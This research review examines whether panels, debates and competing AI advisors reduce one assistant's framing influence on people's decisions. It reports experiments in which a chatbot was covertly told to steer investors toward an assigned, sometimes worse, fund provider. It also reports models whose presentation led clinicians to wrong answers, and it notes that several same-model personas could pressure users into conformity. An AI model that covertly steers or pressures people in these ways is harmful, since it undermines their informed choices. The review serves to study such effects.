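# Plural and adversarial AI advisors as a check on one assistant's framing

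## How an assistant's framing moves a decision, and how to measure it

Plural and adversarial AI advisors give a person more than one account of a question, or one account with a challenge attached, before she decides. Even an honest AI assistant has to choose what to put first, which options to list and what to leave out, and those choices can steer the reader. Designers of plural systems try to weaken that influence with extra advisors, an opponent, a list of gaps in the answer or a control that the user can set. Whether these measures weaken it has to be tested, but many of the available experiments instead measure whether people reached the right answer or how far they relied on the advice.

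Suppose an accountant at a public hospital asks an assistant whether to accept a job at a young software company. The company would pay her 20% more, but she would give up a generous pension. Of firms that age and size, 60% are still trading five years later and 40% have closed. The assistant could start with the raise, describe the skills she would gain, note that most such firms are still trading after five years, and mention the pension last. Or it could start with the pension, work out what it would be worth at 67, note that four in ten such firms close within five years, and mention the raise last. Every statement in both answers is true, but many people would lean towards accepting after reading the first and towards staying after reading the second.

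The accountant is the decider, the person who receives the advice and makes the choice (some writers say "principal"). Each answer gives her question a frame, a way of presenting it that stresses some considerations over others.

### Emphasis, wording, omission and options

The growth and security answers emphasize different considerations, and one states the survival rate as a gain while the other states the same rate as a loss. Druckman (2001) gives an example of each kind of difference. Presenting a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety, which is an emphasis frame, can change people's opinions about the rally. Describing policies against a disease in lives saved or lives lost can change which policy people prefer, even though the two descriptions are logically equivalent.

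The distinction affects how to interpret a change of mind. Anyone who knows that 60% of firms survive can work out that 40% do not, so someone who accepts after hearing one number and declines after hearing the other has been inconsistent. A change of mind caused by emphasis is harder to judge. The accountant may have needed the reminder about the pension, and if it changes her mind, she may be deciding better.

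Omitting a fact can steer her more than de-emphasizing it. If the assistant never mentions that leaving now would cut the pension she has already earned, she may have no chance to weigh that loss. The choice of options can also steer her. An answer can treat accepting and declining evenly but never suggest asking the hospital to match the offer. Reordering the paragraphs would soften an emphasis frame, but it wouldn't supply a missing fact or option.

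The decider's own question can also introduce gain-loss wording. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven large language models high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as either a gain or a loss. The category of recommendation changed in 32.4% of complete groups. Most of the changes involved uncertainty, and direct reversals were less common. The shifts were larger than the ordinary variation between repeated runs, and they shrank substantially when the researchers put the probabilities into a standard form. The experiment did not measure how people acted on the advice.

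*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measures framing by its effect on choices. Each model read a scenario, could open up to zero, two, three or four of seven information cards, and then chose between a safe option and a gamble. Access to cards narrowed the difference between choices under gain and loss wording in most models. In the balanced comparison, however, the difference fell within the researchers' 10-point threshold in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit; wording still swayed the choice in 10, and 6 were inconclusive. Students showed a 19-point difference after opening no card or one card, and no clear difference after opening more. The student results don't establish that information reduces framing effects, because students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may be people whom wording affects less,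 and because each topic appeared in only one wording.

### How a consideration comes to count

Psychologists who study framing commonly divide the process into three steps. First, a consideration must be available, meaning the person has it in memory and understands it. It must then become accessible, meaning it comes to mind at the moment of judgement, which is more likely if it was mentioned recently or repeatedly. Finally, the person must judge it applicable, meaning relevant to this choice and strong enough to affect it.

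The accountant may know that she has a pension but not how much of it she would lose by leaving early. If so, the loss is not yet available to her, and no reminder about "security" will bring it to mind. Once she learns of it, an answer that opens with the pension makes the loss more accessible than one that opens with the raise. She may still decide that the loss does not apply, perhaps because she plans to leave the hospital within a year anyway.

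We can write her judgement of the offer as a weighted sum, $J = \sum_i w_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is how well the new job does on consideration $i$ and $w_i$ is how much that consideration counts. Suppose the job scores +4 on pay and −5 on security. With weights of 0.6 on pay and 0.4 on security, the total is 2.4 − 2.0 = +0.4, and she accepts. If the weights are swapped, the total is 1.6 − 3.0 = −1.4, and she stays, even though the job hasn't changed. An emphasis frame changes the weights, whereas an argument that the company is safer than she thought would change the score $v_i$ for security. If the assistant leaves out a consideration that she would not have thought of herself, its weight is zero.

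A decider can resist an assistant's framing at the step where she judges whether a consideration applies, since she can notice a consideration and still reject it. Most plural designs rest on the hope that an opposing frame will prompt her to do so. This is less likely to work for omissions, because she cannot assess a consideration that neither answer contains and that she does not already know.

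### Evidence that one advisor can steer a choice

People already take advice from AI on decisions where being steered would cost them money. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 UK retail investors in which 54% had used AI to get investment-related information. The paper's own experiment directly estimates how far an AI advisor can move a financial choice.

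Participants first decided how much of a fixed income of 100 units per period to invest in an index fund, and then chose between two providers of that fund. Provider A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. Market growth multiplies both investments by the same factor, so which provider is better depends only on the fees and the amount invested. Before growth, someone who invests 40 units per period keeps (40 − 2) × 0.91 = 34.6 with A and (40 − 6) × 0.97 = 33.0 with B. Someone who invests 100 keeps 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. A is better below about 67 units per period and B above it. The researchers could therefore score every choice as right or wrong without knowing the person's appetite for risk.

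Some participants could talk to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers instructed it to promote one provider, picked at random, without telling the participants. The share of investors who chose the better provider was 63.7% without advice, 87.2% when the chatbot promoted that provider, and 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. A notice that the investor's bank had a financial interest made no detectable difference. Human lay advisors on commission had a smaller effect, with corresponding shares of 80.1% and 48.8%.

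This evidence concerns persuasion towards an assigned product, measured by the quality of the choice, and does not isolate framing. The chatbot could stress the low commission, leave out the management fee, recommend a provider outright or argue badly, and the design does not separate the effects of these. The transcripts help only a little. Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbot and the human advisors relied on similar arguments and gave clear recommendations at similar rates. A persuasiveness score statistically accounted for a considerable share of the chatbot's advantage, but GPT-5 mini both assigned that score and wrote the chatbot's side of the conversations.

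Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying framing in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. They define "rhetorical misalignment" as a model presenting information in a way that leads people to make worse decisions than they would if they used the same information rationally. In their human study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing examination, read a model's analysis, and could then revise their answers. Participants changed 27.58% of answers on average across eight models, and overall accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. In 2.81% of cases, on average, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. In a case about earwax, for example, one participant abandoned the correct answer because the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss,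 although the patient reported hearing well.

The participants' written reasons suggest that presentation influenced their decisions. The most common pattern, found in 58.9% of coded cases, was deference to the AI as an authority. But the human study measured accuracy and revision, and it cannot separate the effect of wording from that of content. The models' answers were wrong in 35% of trials, and different models supplied different facts. Participants also read an analysis before they revised, so some of the harmful switches may have been ordinary second thoughts.

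Cheng and colleagues held the content fixed by giving the models a common pool of neutral claims to express, and they replaced the human readers with two simulated ones, both running on DeepSeek-V3.1. They prompted one reader to update its beliefs by the rules of probability and the other to show human biases, and treated disagreement between them as a sign that wording could matter. The readers disagreed in 1.1% of cases on text from GPT-5.1 and in 14.6% on text from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model. When the models chose their own content, disagreement over GPT-5.1's text rose to 9.9%. If real readers behave at all like these, the selection of material is a bigger worry with strong models than the wording, and a safeguard that only neutralised wording would miss most of the problem. That is a big assumption, because one of the simulated readers was told to show biases.

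Steering does not require a conversation either. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues studied writing assistants whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side of a social issue. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and the study appeared in *Science Advances* on March 11, 2026. The biased suggestions covertly changed users' attitudes, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The study measured attitudes rather than decisions. Because the suggestions favoured a side, this is also persuasion, though less overt than the fund chatbot's.

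### The framing gap and displacement

An experimenter needs two quantities to test whether a safeguard reduces framing influence. The framing gap is the difference in decisions between people who see one frame and people who see the opposing frame. Displacement is how far decisions under a given display are from those of a control group that sees no frame.

In an invented example, a city asks residents about a charge for driving into the centre. Among residents who read an answer about cleaner air (frame A), 68% support the charge. Among those who read an answer about the cost to commuters (frame B), 44% do. In a control group that reads neither answer, 55% do. The framing gap is 68 − 44 = 24 percentage points. Compared with the control group, frame A raises support by 13 points and frame B lowers it by 11.

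Suppose designers now try two plural displays, X and Y, that each show both answers. Half the residents see a version that leads with frame A, and half see one that leads with frame B.

| Display | Support, A alone or leading | Support, B alone or leading | Framing gap | Displacement from 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single advisor | 68 | 44 | 24 | +13 and −11 |
| Plural display X | 58 | 52 | 6 | +3 and −3 |
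| Plural display Y | 44 | 44 | 0 | −11 and −11 |

Display Y is better than X if we consider only the framing gap, because the order of the answers no longer affects people's decisions. But everyone who sees Y decides as they would have after seeing frame B alone. This could happen if the commuter's story is so vivid that it persuades people wherever it appears on the page. Display X leaves a small gap and keeps people's decisions close to the control group's. Without a control group, experimenters could not tell these outcomes apart.

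The control group's 55% is a baseline for measuring displacement, not the correct answer. Its members may know very little about traffic, and a display that taught them something would also displace their choices. In the fund experiment, the chatbot that promoted the better provider displaced choices by more than 20 points, which benefited the investors. To call a displacement harmful, a researcher needs a further standard, such as a known right answer or the priorities each person wrote down before seeing any advice.

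Chance also produces gaps. With 300 people in each group, the 6-point gap under display X would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so the experiment could not distinguish it from a gap of zero or of 13 points. The fall from 24 to 6 would be easier to establish, because it is a difference of 18 points with a margin of error of 11. Showing that a display reduces the framing effect therefore takes much less data than showing that it removes the effect.

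### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose supporting the charge is the right answer. With a single advisor and equal numbers of residents under each frame, average accuracy is (68 + 44) / 2 = 56%. Under display X it is 55%. The display cuts the framing gap by three quarters and lowers accuracy by one percentage point, so someone who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that it had achieved nothing.

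Averaging also hides the effect in real data. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, which provider was promoted made a difference of 53 points between the two neutral-chatbot conditions. But the average of the two conditions is 60.8% correct, close to the 63.7% of people who had no advice, which makes it look as if the chatbot hardly mattered.

Reliance measures have a similar weakness. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. A display that made people distrust every advisor would reduce over-reliance and might also close the framing gap, but only because people had stopped using the advice. A choice like the accountant's depends on how much she cares about money and security, so there is no correct answer against which to score accuracy or reliance.

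### Signs of overload

Any plural design asks the decider to read more. Overload is a state in which the added material makes the decision worse, slower or more dependent on shortcuts. An experimenter can look for it in what people do:

- They open one advisor's answer and leave the others unread.
- They spend longer on the decision but cannot state the main reason against their choice.
- They count how many advisors favour each option, or copy the recommendation in a summary.
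- Their choice changes when the same answers appear in a different order.
- They postpone the decision or fall back on whatever happens by default.
- They choose against priorities that they wrote down beforehand.

Extra time alone is the weakest of these signs, because careful reading also takes time. Unread answers and order effects deserve more attention, since a decider who reads only the top answer has only one advisor again, and whoever sets the order regains the influence that using several advisors was meant to reduce.

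### Five designs

Designers can try to shrink the framing gap in five main ways. A panel shows the decider separate answers from several advisors, preferably with different priors (a prior is what an advisor or decider believes or favours before seeing the case). In a debate, two advisors argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. A devil's advocate attacks whatever is currently proposed, so it would argue against the software job if the accountant leaned towards taking it and for the job if she leaned towards staying. An omission list gives considerations or options that an answer left out, such as a counter-offer from the hospital. User-controlled emphasis lets the decider set how much the advice stresses each value or criterion, so the accountant, not the assistant, chooses how much prominence the pension gets.

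## Panels of advisors with different starting points

The idea of protecting a decision-maker by providing several advisors comes from the study of government. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George considered a president whose departments disagree about foreign policy. George thought the president should use the disagreement by running a managed debate, which George called "multiple advocacy", rather than discourage it or let the departments bargain until they reach a position.

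In this system, the president must make sure that the advocates together cover the options worth considering. He must also even out their resources or compensate for the differences, and find and correct faults in the process before they affect his choice. George identified nine types of fault by examining US decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation.

A note to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* gives an example of an option that nobody would argue for. According to I. M. Destler, who studied how presidents organize foreign policy, only the Army really wanted biological weapons. But the question didn't reach the president, because neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the political damage of recommending a change. Destler gave a formal study procedure at the National Security Council much of the credit for Nixon's later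 decision to renounce the weapons.

Advocates can be unequal. One may have the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, or allies in Congress and the press, while another has only a good argument. Multiple advocacy also takes time, so it is harder to sustain in a crisis, when the president most needs someone to examine the options from several sides.

George wanted the president's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs to manage the debate and give up advising the president on policy, defending existing policies in public, guarding the president's personal power and carrying out decisions. An official with so few other roles might not have enough influence to manage powerful colleagues. With an AI panel, the worry is instead that the interface designer has too much influence, because the designer chooses the advisors, sets their order and may write the summary.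 A company that includes its own model on the panel it manages has much the same conflict of roles that George warned about.

The evidence for multiple advocacy is historical. George (1972), in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, cites the Indochina decision of 1954, the proposed multilateral nuclear force for NATO and the Cuban missile crisis as cases in which multiple advocacy played a useful role. These are one scholar's judgements, and they don't measure accuracy, reliance or framing influence. We also can't know what the presidents would have decided without the debate.

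### Where different priors come from

An AI panel needs advisors that lean in different directions before they see the accountant's question. Designers can use models from different developers, train models on different material, or instruct one model to play different characters, called personas.

Users can already compare models from different developers easily. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes TeamAI, a workspace where users send one prompt to several models and see the outputs side by side. The models may still have similar priors, however. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews mixed evidence on this. Buyl and colleagues tested 19 models from several developers and found that they reflected their creators' ideologies, which suggests that a mixed panel would disagree on some political questions. But most of the larger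 models that researchers have tested lean slightly left on average, although they differ on particular issues even within one model family.

Training can change priors more deliberately. In Feng and colleagues' modular pluralism system, a main model works with several smaller ones, each trained further on text from a different political or cultural community. The smaller models lean in different directions before anyone gives them a case. However, the main model may summarize their answers or select just one. The decider has a panel only if she can see the separate answers, because otherwise the main model can reintroduce a single frame when it combines them.

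Personas require the fewest resources of any option, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend them. Their mock-up shows a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answering the same user. The personas typically run on one model and may share its memory of the conversation. A model usually adopts its assigned character at first, but Li and colleagues found significant drift within about eight turns of conversation.

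The differences between personas may also be shallow. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared four models' answers with survey data from Egypt and the United States and found a Western bias with every prompting method they tried. When Shi and Haupt had models simulate 277 professional philosophers, the simulated answers agreed on questions that divide real philosophers.

Whether this matters depends on what is wrong with the original answer. If one persona argues for growth and another for security, the accountant gets a case for each, which may be all she needs. But if the underlying model lacks the information that leaving early would cut the pension she has already earned, both personas will probably miss it. A model from another developer is somewhat more likely to mention it. Giving the advisors different documents to search might help more than giving them different personalities, because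 an advisor with the pension rules can add a fact that the others lack.

### Arranging the panel

Ghosh and colleagues set out eight design choices. Designers must decide how many personas to show, how much they should differ, and whether their answers appear side by side, in turn or in a hierarchy. They must also decide how to label each persona and how much weight to give it at each stage. The other choices are who draws up the list of personas, whether the list changes during the conversation, and how far the user can alter it.

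Several of these choices could bring back the influence that a panel is supposed to reduce. In a hierarchy, one main voice answers and the user sees dissent only if she asks, so a user who never asks effectively has a single advisor. If she chooses the personas, she may invite only criticism she finds comfortable, and if the company chooses them, it decides which views she hears. Personas that differ only in tone would reinforce any bias they share. Ghosh and colleagues expect that if personas had nothing in common, users would be unable to weigh one against another.

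Ghosh and colleagues base their suggested panel size on role-playing games, where a player who controls a party typically has three to five active voices, and they connect this range to the limits of working memory. The range is a sensible starting point, but directing a healer and a fighter is quite different from comparing pension advice as an accountant. Their paper, *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, is a narrative review that proposes a design and contains no user experiment. They call for studies that compare multi-persona interfaces with single-persona ones, and they raise the possibility that users will learn to predict the Skeptic's objections and stop paying attention to them.

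### Why similar advisors add little

We can calculate how much a panel should help if its members share some of their biases. Let an advisor's bias be the distance by which its answer pushes the decider away from the choice she would have made without a frame. Suppose that these biases have variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two advisors' biases have correlation $\rho$. If the decider gives $k$ advisors equal weight, the variance of their average bias is

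$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right].$$

The first term on the left adds up the advisors' own variances, and the second adds up what they have in common. Increasing $k$ shrinks only the part they do not share.

| Correlation between biases | One advisor | Three advisors | Five advisors | Unlimited advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
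| 0.2 | 1.00σ² | 0.47σ² | 0.36σ² | 0.20σ² |
| 0.7 | 1.00σ² | 0.80σ² | 0.76σ² | 0.70σ² |

With a correlation of 0.7, going from three advisors to five reduces the variance only from 0.80σ² to 0.76σ² and gives the decider two more answers to read. Three advisors with a correlation of 0.2 do much better than any number with a correlation of 0.7. Tsuchiya and Baba note that the Hugging Face library lists more than 120,000 language models, but having so many to choose from makes little difference if their mistakes are similar. A designer would do better to look for one model that makes different mistakes.

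The formula describes how biases vary around their average. If all the advisors also share a bias of $\mu$, the panel's expected squared bias is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2[\rho + (1-\rho)/k]$, and adding advisors does not reduce $\mu^2$. The decider's wording can create a shared bias. Zhang and colleagues found that wording a question in terms of gains or losses could change a model's recommendation. If the accountant asks about the 40% chance that the company will close, every advisor receives the loss wording. The panel could put the question into a standard form first, or give some advisors the gain wording and others the loss wording.

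To apply the formula to a real panel, a designer would need to know how strongly the models' biases correlate. The studies that Ghosh and colleagues review measure similarity in other ways. Sorensen and colleagues found that answers from models in the LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 families varied less after alignment training, with about 50% less entropy. These models are now old, and two models can each give a narrow range of answers without giving the same ones. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT produced ideas more like one another's than people who used a different creativity tool. This is evidence that one model pushes many users in a similar direction, but it doesn't measure the correlation between two models either.

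### Second opinions and larger panels

Most experiments on people who receive several pieces of advice have used questions with right answers. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) studied the effect of adding a second opinion to an AI recommendation. In its third experiment, 336 people judged the sentiment of texts and could request second opinions. Among those who requested at least one, over-reliance on the AI fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. This is possibly because rare disagreement is a useful warning, whereas frequent disagreement leaves people unsure whom to trust. Having the option did not slow people down, although second opinions had increased decision time in the first two experiments. The third experiment measured reliance on the AI, not the influence of its framing.

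Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 participants through a Japanese crowdsourcing site to test larger panels, and 260 of them saw one, three or five AI advisors. Each participant worked on one of three tasks: predicting whether someone in 1990s US census data earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. For each of 50 cases, they made an initial prediction, read the advice, and then gave a final answer.

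The advisors were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of tests on their features. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that each got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right, and used GPT-4o to turn the reasons behind each prediction into a short explanation. The trees differed because the researchers trained them on different random samples of the data and features. This design isolates the effect of panel size, but the trees have no values and do not choose which considerations to stress the way a chatbot advising the accountant would.

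Participants were right 64% of the time on average before they saw any advice. On the income task, average final accuracy was 70.6% with one advisor and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. Both improvements were statistically significant. Panel size had no significant effect on the reoffending task. Five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task, though the difference on the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064).

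Agreement among the advisors had a much larger effect than the number of advisors. The table shows what participants in the three-advisor groups did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous panel | Switched to a correct majority: split panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: split panel |
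|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

People followed the panel more often when it was unanimous, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it only about a fifth of the time when all three advisors were wrong. A dissenting advisor reduced over-reliance by helping people keep correct answers, but increased under-reliance by making them reject correct advice more often.

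In the five-advisor panels, a single dissenter reduced conformity but also made some decisions worse. Switching fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The smaller fall on the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. On the reoffending task, however, accuracy among people who had initially disagreed with the majority fell from 67% under unanimity to 37% with one dissenter. Unanimous panels tend to be right more often than divided ones, so people who ignore how strongly the advisors agree lose useful information.

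### Did five advisors overload people?

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of further improvement with five advisors to confusion. When the panel split three to two, final accuracy did not differ significantly from initial accuracy on any task. They argue that a nearly even split left participants hesitant and overloaded. Some participants wrote that disagreement confused them.

The questionnaire gives this explanation little support. On a scale from 0 to 6, average ratings of how confusing the AI support was ranged from 1.8 to 2.6. Neither these ratings nor those of how much the AI had eased the burden of deciding differed significantly by panel size on any task. The questionnaire came after all 50 cases, so it could have missed confusion that arose only in the closest splits. Confidence fell after three-to-two splits on the income and reoffending tasks, but that is a reasonable response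 to such a narrow majority.

Similarity among the advisors could explain much of the result, and the published averages allow a rough estimate of how similar the trees were. On the income task, participants with three advisors ended up agreeing with the majority in 97% of cases when the panel was unanimous, 73% when it was split, and 89% overall. The panel must therefore have been unanimous in about two thirds of cases, whereas three independent advisors with 70% accuracy would be unanimous in only 37%. This implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two trees' errors for income. The same calculation gives 0.4 for reoffending and 0.3 for dating.

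Suppose the correlation is 0.4 because some cases are harder for every tree, and the chance of a correct prediction follows a beta distribution, a standard model for a probability that varies by case. A majority vote would be right 70% of the time with one tree, 72% with three and 73% with five. With independent trees, the figures would be 70%, 78% and 84%. Even a decider who combined the votes perfectly would gain only about one point by going from three trees to five, and an experiment with about 30 people in each group has almost no chance of detecting that. Counting the votes of similar trees would therefore also produce the levelling-off that Tsuchiya and Baba treat as a sign that people were doing something other than counting votes.

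The same model predicts how often the majority would be right after each kind of vote. With five advisors, it would be right in 85% of unanimous cases, 67% of four-to-one splits and 55% of three-to-two splits. If the real trees behaved like this, a three-to-two majority's advice was of little use to people who were already right 64% of the time on average. Confusion may still have played some part, since final accuracy improved on all three tasks after two-to-one splits, where the model predicts the majority would be right only 59% of the time. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare splits whose majorities were equally accurate and record how long people spent on each.

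### The same arguments in more voices

The accountant's question has no right answer, so a panel could affect her differently. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied opinions about whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. They analysed data from 93 participants, who discussed both topics with one, three or five AI agents. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

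Every agent in a group took the same side. The researchers also kept the arguments the same whether one agent presented them all or three or five agents took turns, so any difference between the groups came from the number of agents, not the amount of material. Because the agents shared one point of view, the study tested something close to the opposite of showing people several perspectives. Ghosh and colleagues nonetheless cite it in support of that practice, at one point describing the agents as having distinct stances.

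When the agents disagreed with participants, those who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while those who talked to one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. Song and colleagues suggest that people may have resisted five agents because they felt coerced, but the experiment did not test this. When the agents agreed with participants, opinions became more extreme with five agents than with three, although neither group differed significantly from the one-agent group.

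On both topics, participants reported more pressure to agree when there were five agents than when there was one. They did not report that the larger groups influenced them more as sources of information. In written answers, 3% of people with one agent mentioned pressure, compared with 12% with three and 20% with five. One participant said that a closing line naming the three agents and announcing that they all agreed "made me feel like an outsider". A product that prints "all advisors recommend this option" above its answers could easily have a similar effect.

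This experiment measured opinion change, so it comes closer to measuring framing influence than the accuracy tests do. It had no control group that went without advice, and it did not calculate a framing gap. But it shows that a panel can influence people more than a single advisor even when it gives them no new information. A company could exploit this by giving one model several names, which is much easier than recruiting several people to say the same thing.

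Tsuchiya and Baba reached a different conclusion about why people conform. Some participants treated agreement among the AIs as evidence that the answer was correct, which makes sense when there is a correct answer to find. The statistical evidence for this is weak. Tsuchiya and Baba calculated 18 correlations between how often people switched and either how much pressure they felt or how intelligent they thought the AI was. Three were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. The written answers are more persuasive, since some people said they had used the majority as a signal and others said they had felt obliged to go along with it.

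Another 88 participants received three advisors with human faces, names and a conversational style. These features made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance in any task. Designers of persona panels therefore have little reason to expect better decisions from adding them, at least when the advice stays the same.

### Testing a panel against one advisor's frame

None of these experiments changed one advisor's frame while keeping the rest of the panel fixed, so none measured whether a panel shrinks the framing gap. In the invented city survey about a driving charge, residents had one advisor, and changing its frame from cleaner air to commuters' costs moved support by 24 percentage points. If the city added two advisors whose answers stayed the same, and residents gave all three equal weight, changing the first advisor's frame should move support by about 24 / 3 = 8 points.

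The gap would be larger if residents gave more weight to whichever answer came first. If the first advisor had 60% of the weight, changing its frame would move support by 0.6 × 24 = 14.4 points. If all three advisors took their frame from the wording of the resident's question, their frames would change together and the gap would stay at 24 points.

With 300 people in each group, an experiment would detect a fall from 24 points to 8 about four times in five. It would need a group that saw no advice in order to measure displacement, and it should vary the order of the answers. It could also compare three personas on one model with three models from different developers, each with and without a line stating how many of the three agree.

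## When competition between biased advisors serves the user

A panel can weaken bias by averaging it out, but rivalry between the advisors can also help. If an advisor loses when the decider believes a rival, it has a reason to mention whatever the rival left out. Economists have studied this effect for decades, mostly among sellers, courts and newspapers, and computer scientists have now applied it to AI assistants. Most of their results are theorems about how good the decider's choices will be. These results do not measure the influence of framing, and some assume it has none.

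### Rivals who reveal what others hide

Suppose the software company can show the accountant its finances, and she can check whatever it shows her. If she knows that the company has the figures, she can infer from its silence that they are not excellent, because a company with excellent finances would publish them. A company with fairly good finances would then publish too, to avoid looking worse than it is, and the same reasoning continues down to the worst company. Economists call this unraveling. It requires only one interested party, provided the decider draws the right conclusion from silence.

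Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argued in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a sophisticated decider who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition between them. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed decider, competition is not generally enough, but it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that competition reveals all the information if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. If the pension makes the offer a bad one, the hospital wants the accountant to know that, and if the offer is good despite the pension, the company does.

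In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, the parties commit in advance to what they will reveal. If two of them commit to revealing everything, neither can hide anything by changing only its own commitment, so full disclosure is stable. Outcomes in which they reveal less may also be stable.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines the incentive to find evidence. If an investigator's reward depends on which decision her evidence produces, a strong argument for one side loses its value to her once she finds an equally strong one for the other, so after finding the first she has little reason to keep looking. Two advocates avoid this problem because each looks for evidence on only one side.

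These models mostly concern evidence that the decider can check. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) instead lets sources lie, with a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. The decider chooses between two actions, and two sources who both know the truth each favour a different one. Adding the opposing source helps the decider if that source's penalty for lying is large enough. If the penalty is small, the added source may introduce more distortion than it removes, and a very sceptical decider can do better with one source than with two.

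### A market of misaligned assistants

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether someone who consults several biased AI assistants can do as well as she would with one that shared her goals completely. Their model runs in this order:

1. Each company commits to a conversation rule, which settles how its assistant will reply at any point in any conversation. Releasing a model with fixed weights is a commitment of this kind.
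2. The decider learns all the rules and chooses how to question the assistants.
3. She observes some facts about her case. The assistants all observe another set of facts.
4. She talks to each assistant privately for a fixed number of rounds and then chooses an action.

Unlike the sides in a debate, which care only about winning, each company cares about which action the user takes. Collina and colleagues study Nash equilibria, in which no company could do better by changing only its own rule.

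Let $u(a,y)$ be the decider's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, from action $a$ when the state of the world is $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be company $i$'s. The central condition is that some weighted average of the companies' utilities comes close to hers:

$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $c$ is a constant. The convex hull of the companies' utilities is the set of all such weighted averages. Every company's utility can be far from the decider's as long as hers lies in this hull, up to the constant $c$, and she doesn't need to know the weights.

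Random error could produce this arrangement. If every company aims at the decider's utility and misses independently, the misses tend to cancel. But with three actions, ten states, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and 95% confidence, Collina and colleagues' formula requires more than 1,400 companies. Fewer might be enough in practice, provided the errors are independent.

### The drug example

Opposed commercial interests can satisfy the condition with only two companies. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI assistants promote the patient's health but also favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose there are two drugs, and each assistant adds $b$ to the value of its sponsor's drug. Averaging the assistants' values with equal weights adds $b/2$ to both drugs. Subtracting $b/2$ recovers the doctor's values exactly, so $\varepsilon = 0$.

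Now add physiotherapy, which has no sponsor. The average still adds $b/2$ to each drug but adds nothing to physiotherapy, and no constant can correct both. The best choice is to subtract $b/4$, which leaves the drugs $b/4$ too high and physiotherapy $b/4$ too low. Unequal weights make the error larger. With invented values for the treatments and a bonus of 0.20, the figures are:

| Treatment | Value to the doctor | Value to company A | Value to company B | Average | Average minus 0.05 |
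|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Drug B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Physiotherapy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Physiotherapy is the best treatment, but drug A ranks first in the average. The theorems guarantee the doctor a result within $2\varepsilon$, here 0.10, of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. Prescribing drug A gives a result only 0.05 worse than physiotherapy, so the guarantee no longer rules out that mistake.

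Competition might still prevent it. Company B values physiotherapy at 0.65 and its rival's drug A at 0.60, so it would gain by telling the doctor about physiotherapy. But suppose each company also values its rival's drug at 0.10 more than the doctor does, perhaps because both companies benefit when doctors get used to prescribing drugs. Company B would then value drug A at 0.70, more than physiotherapy. If the doctor were about to prescribe drug A, neither company would have a reason to mention the better treatment.

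### Three guarantees

The theorems share a short argument. Suppose one company switches to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned assistant would use. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise. That average stays within $\varepsilon$ of the decider's utility, apart from the constant, so she could gain at most $2\varepsilon$ from the switch. Her utility is therefore already within $2\varepsilon$ of what the aligned assistant would give her.

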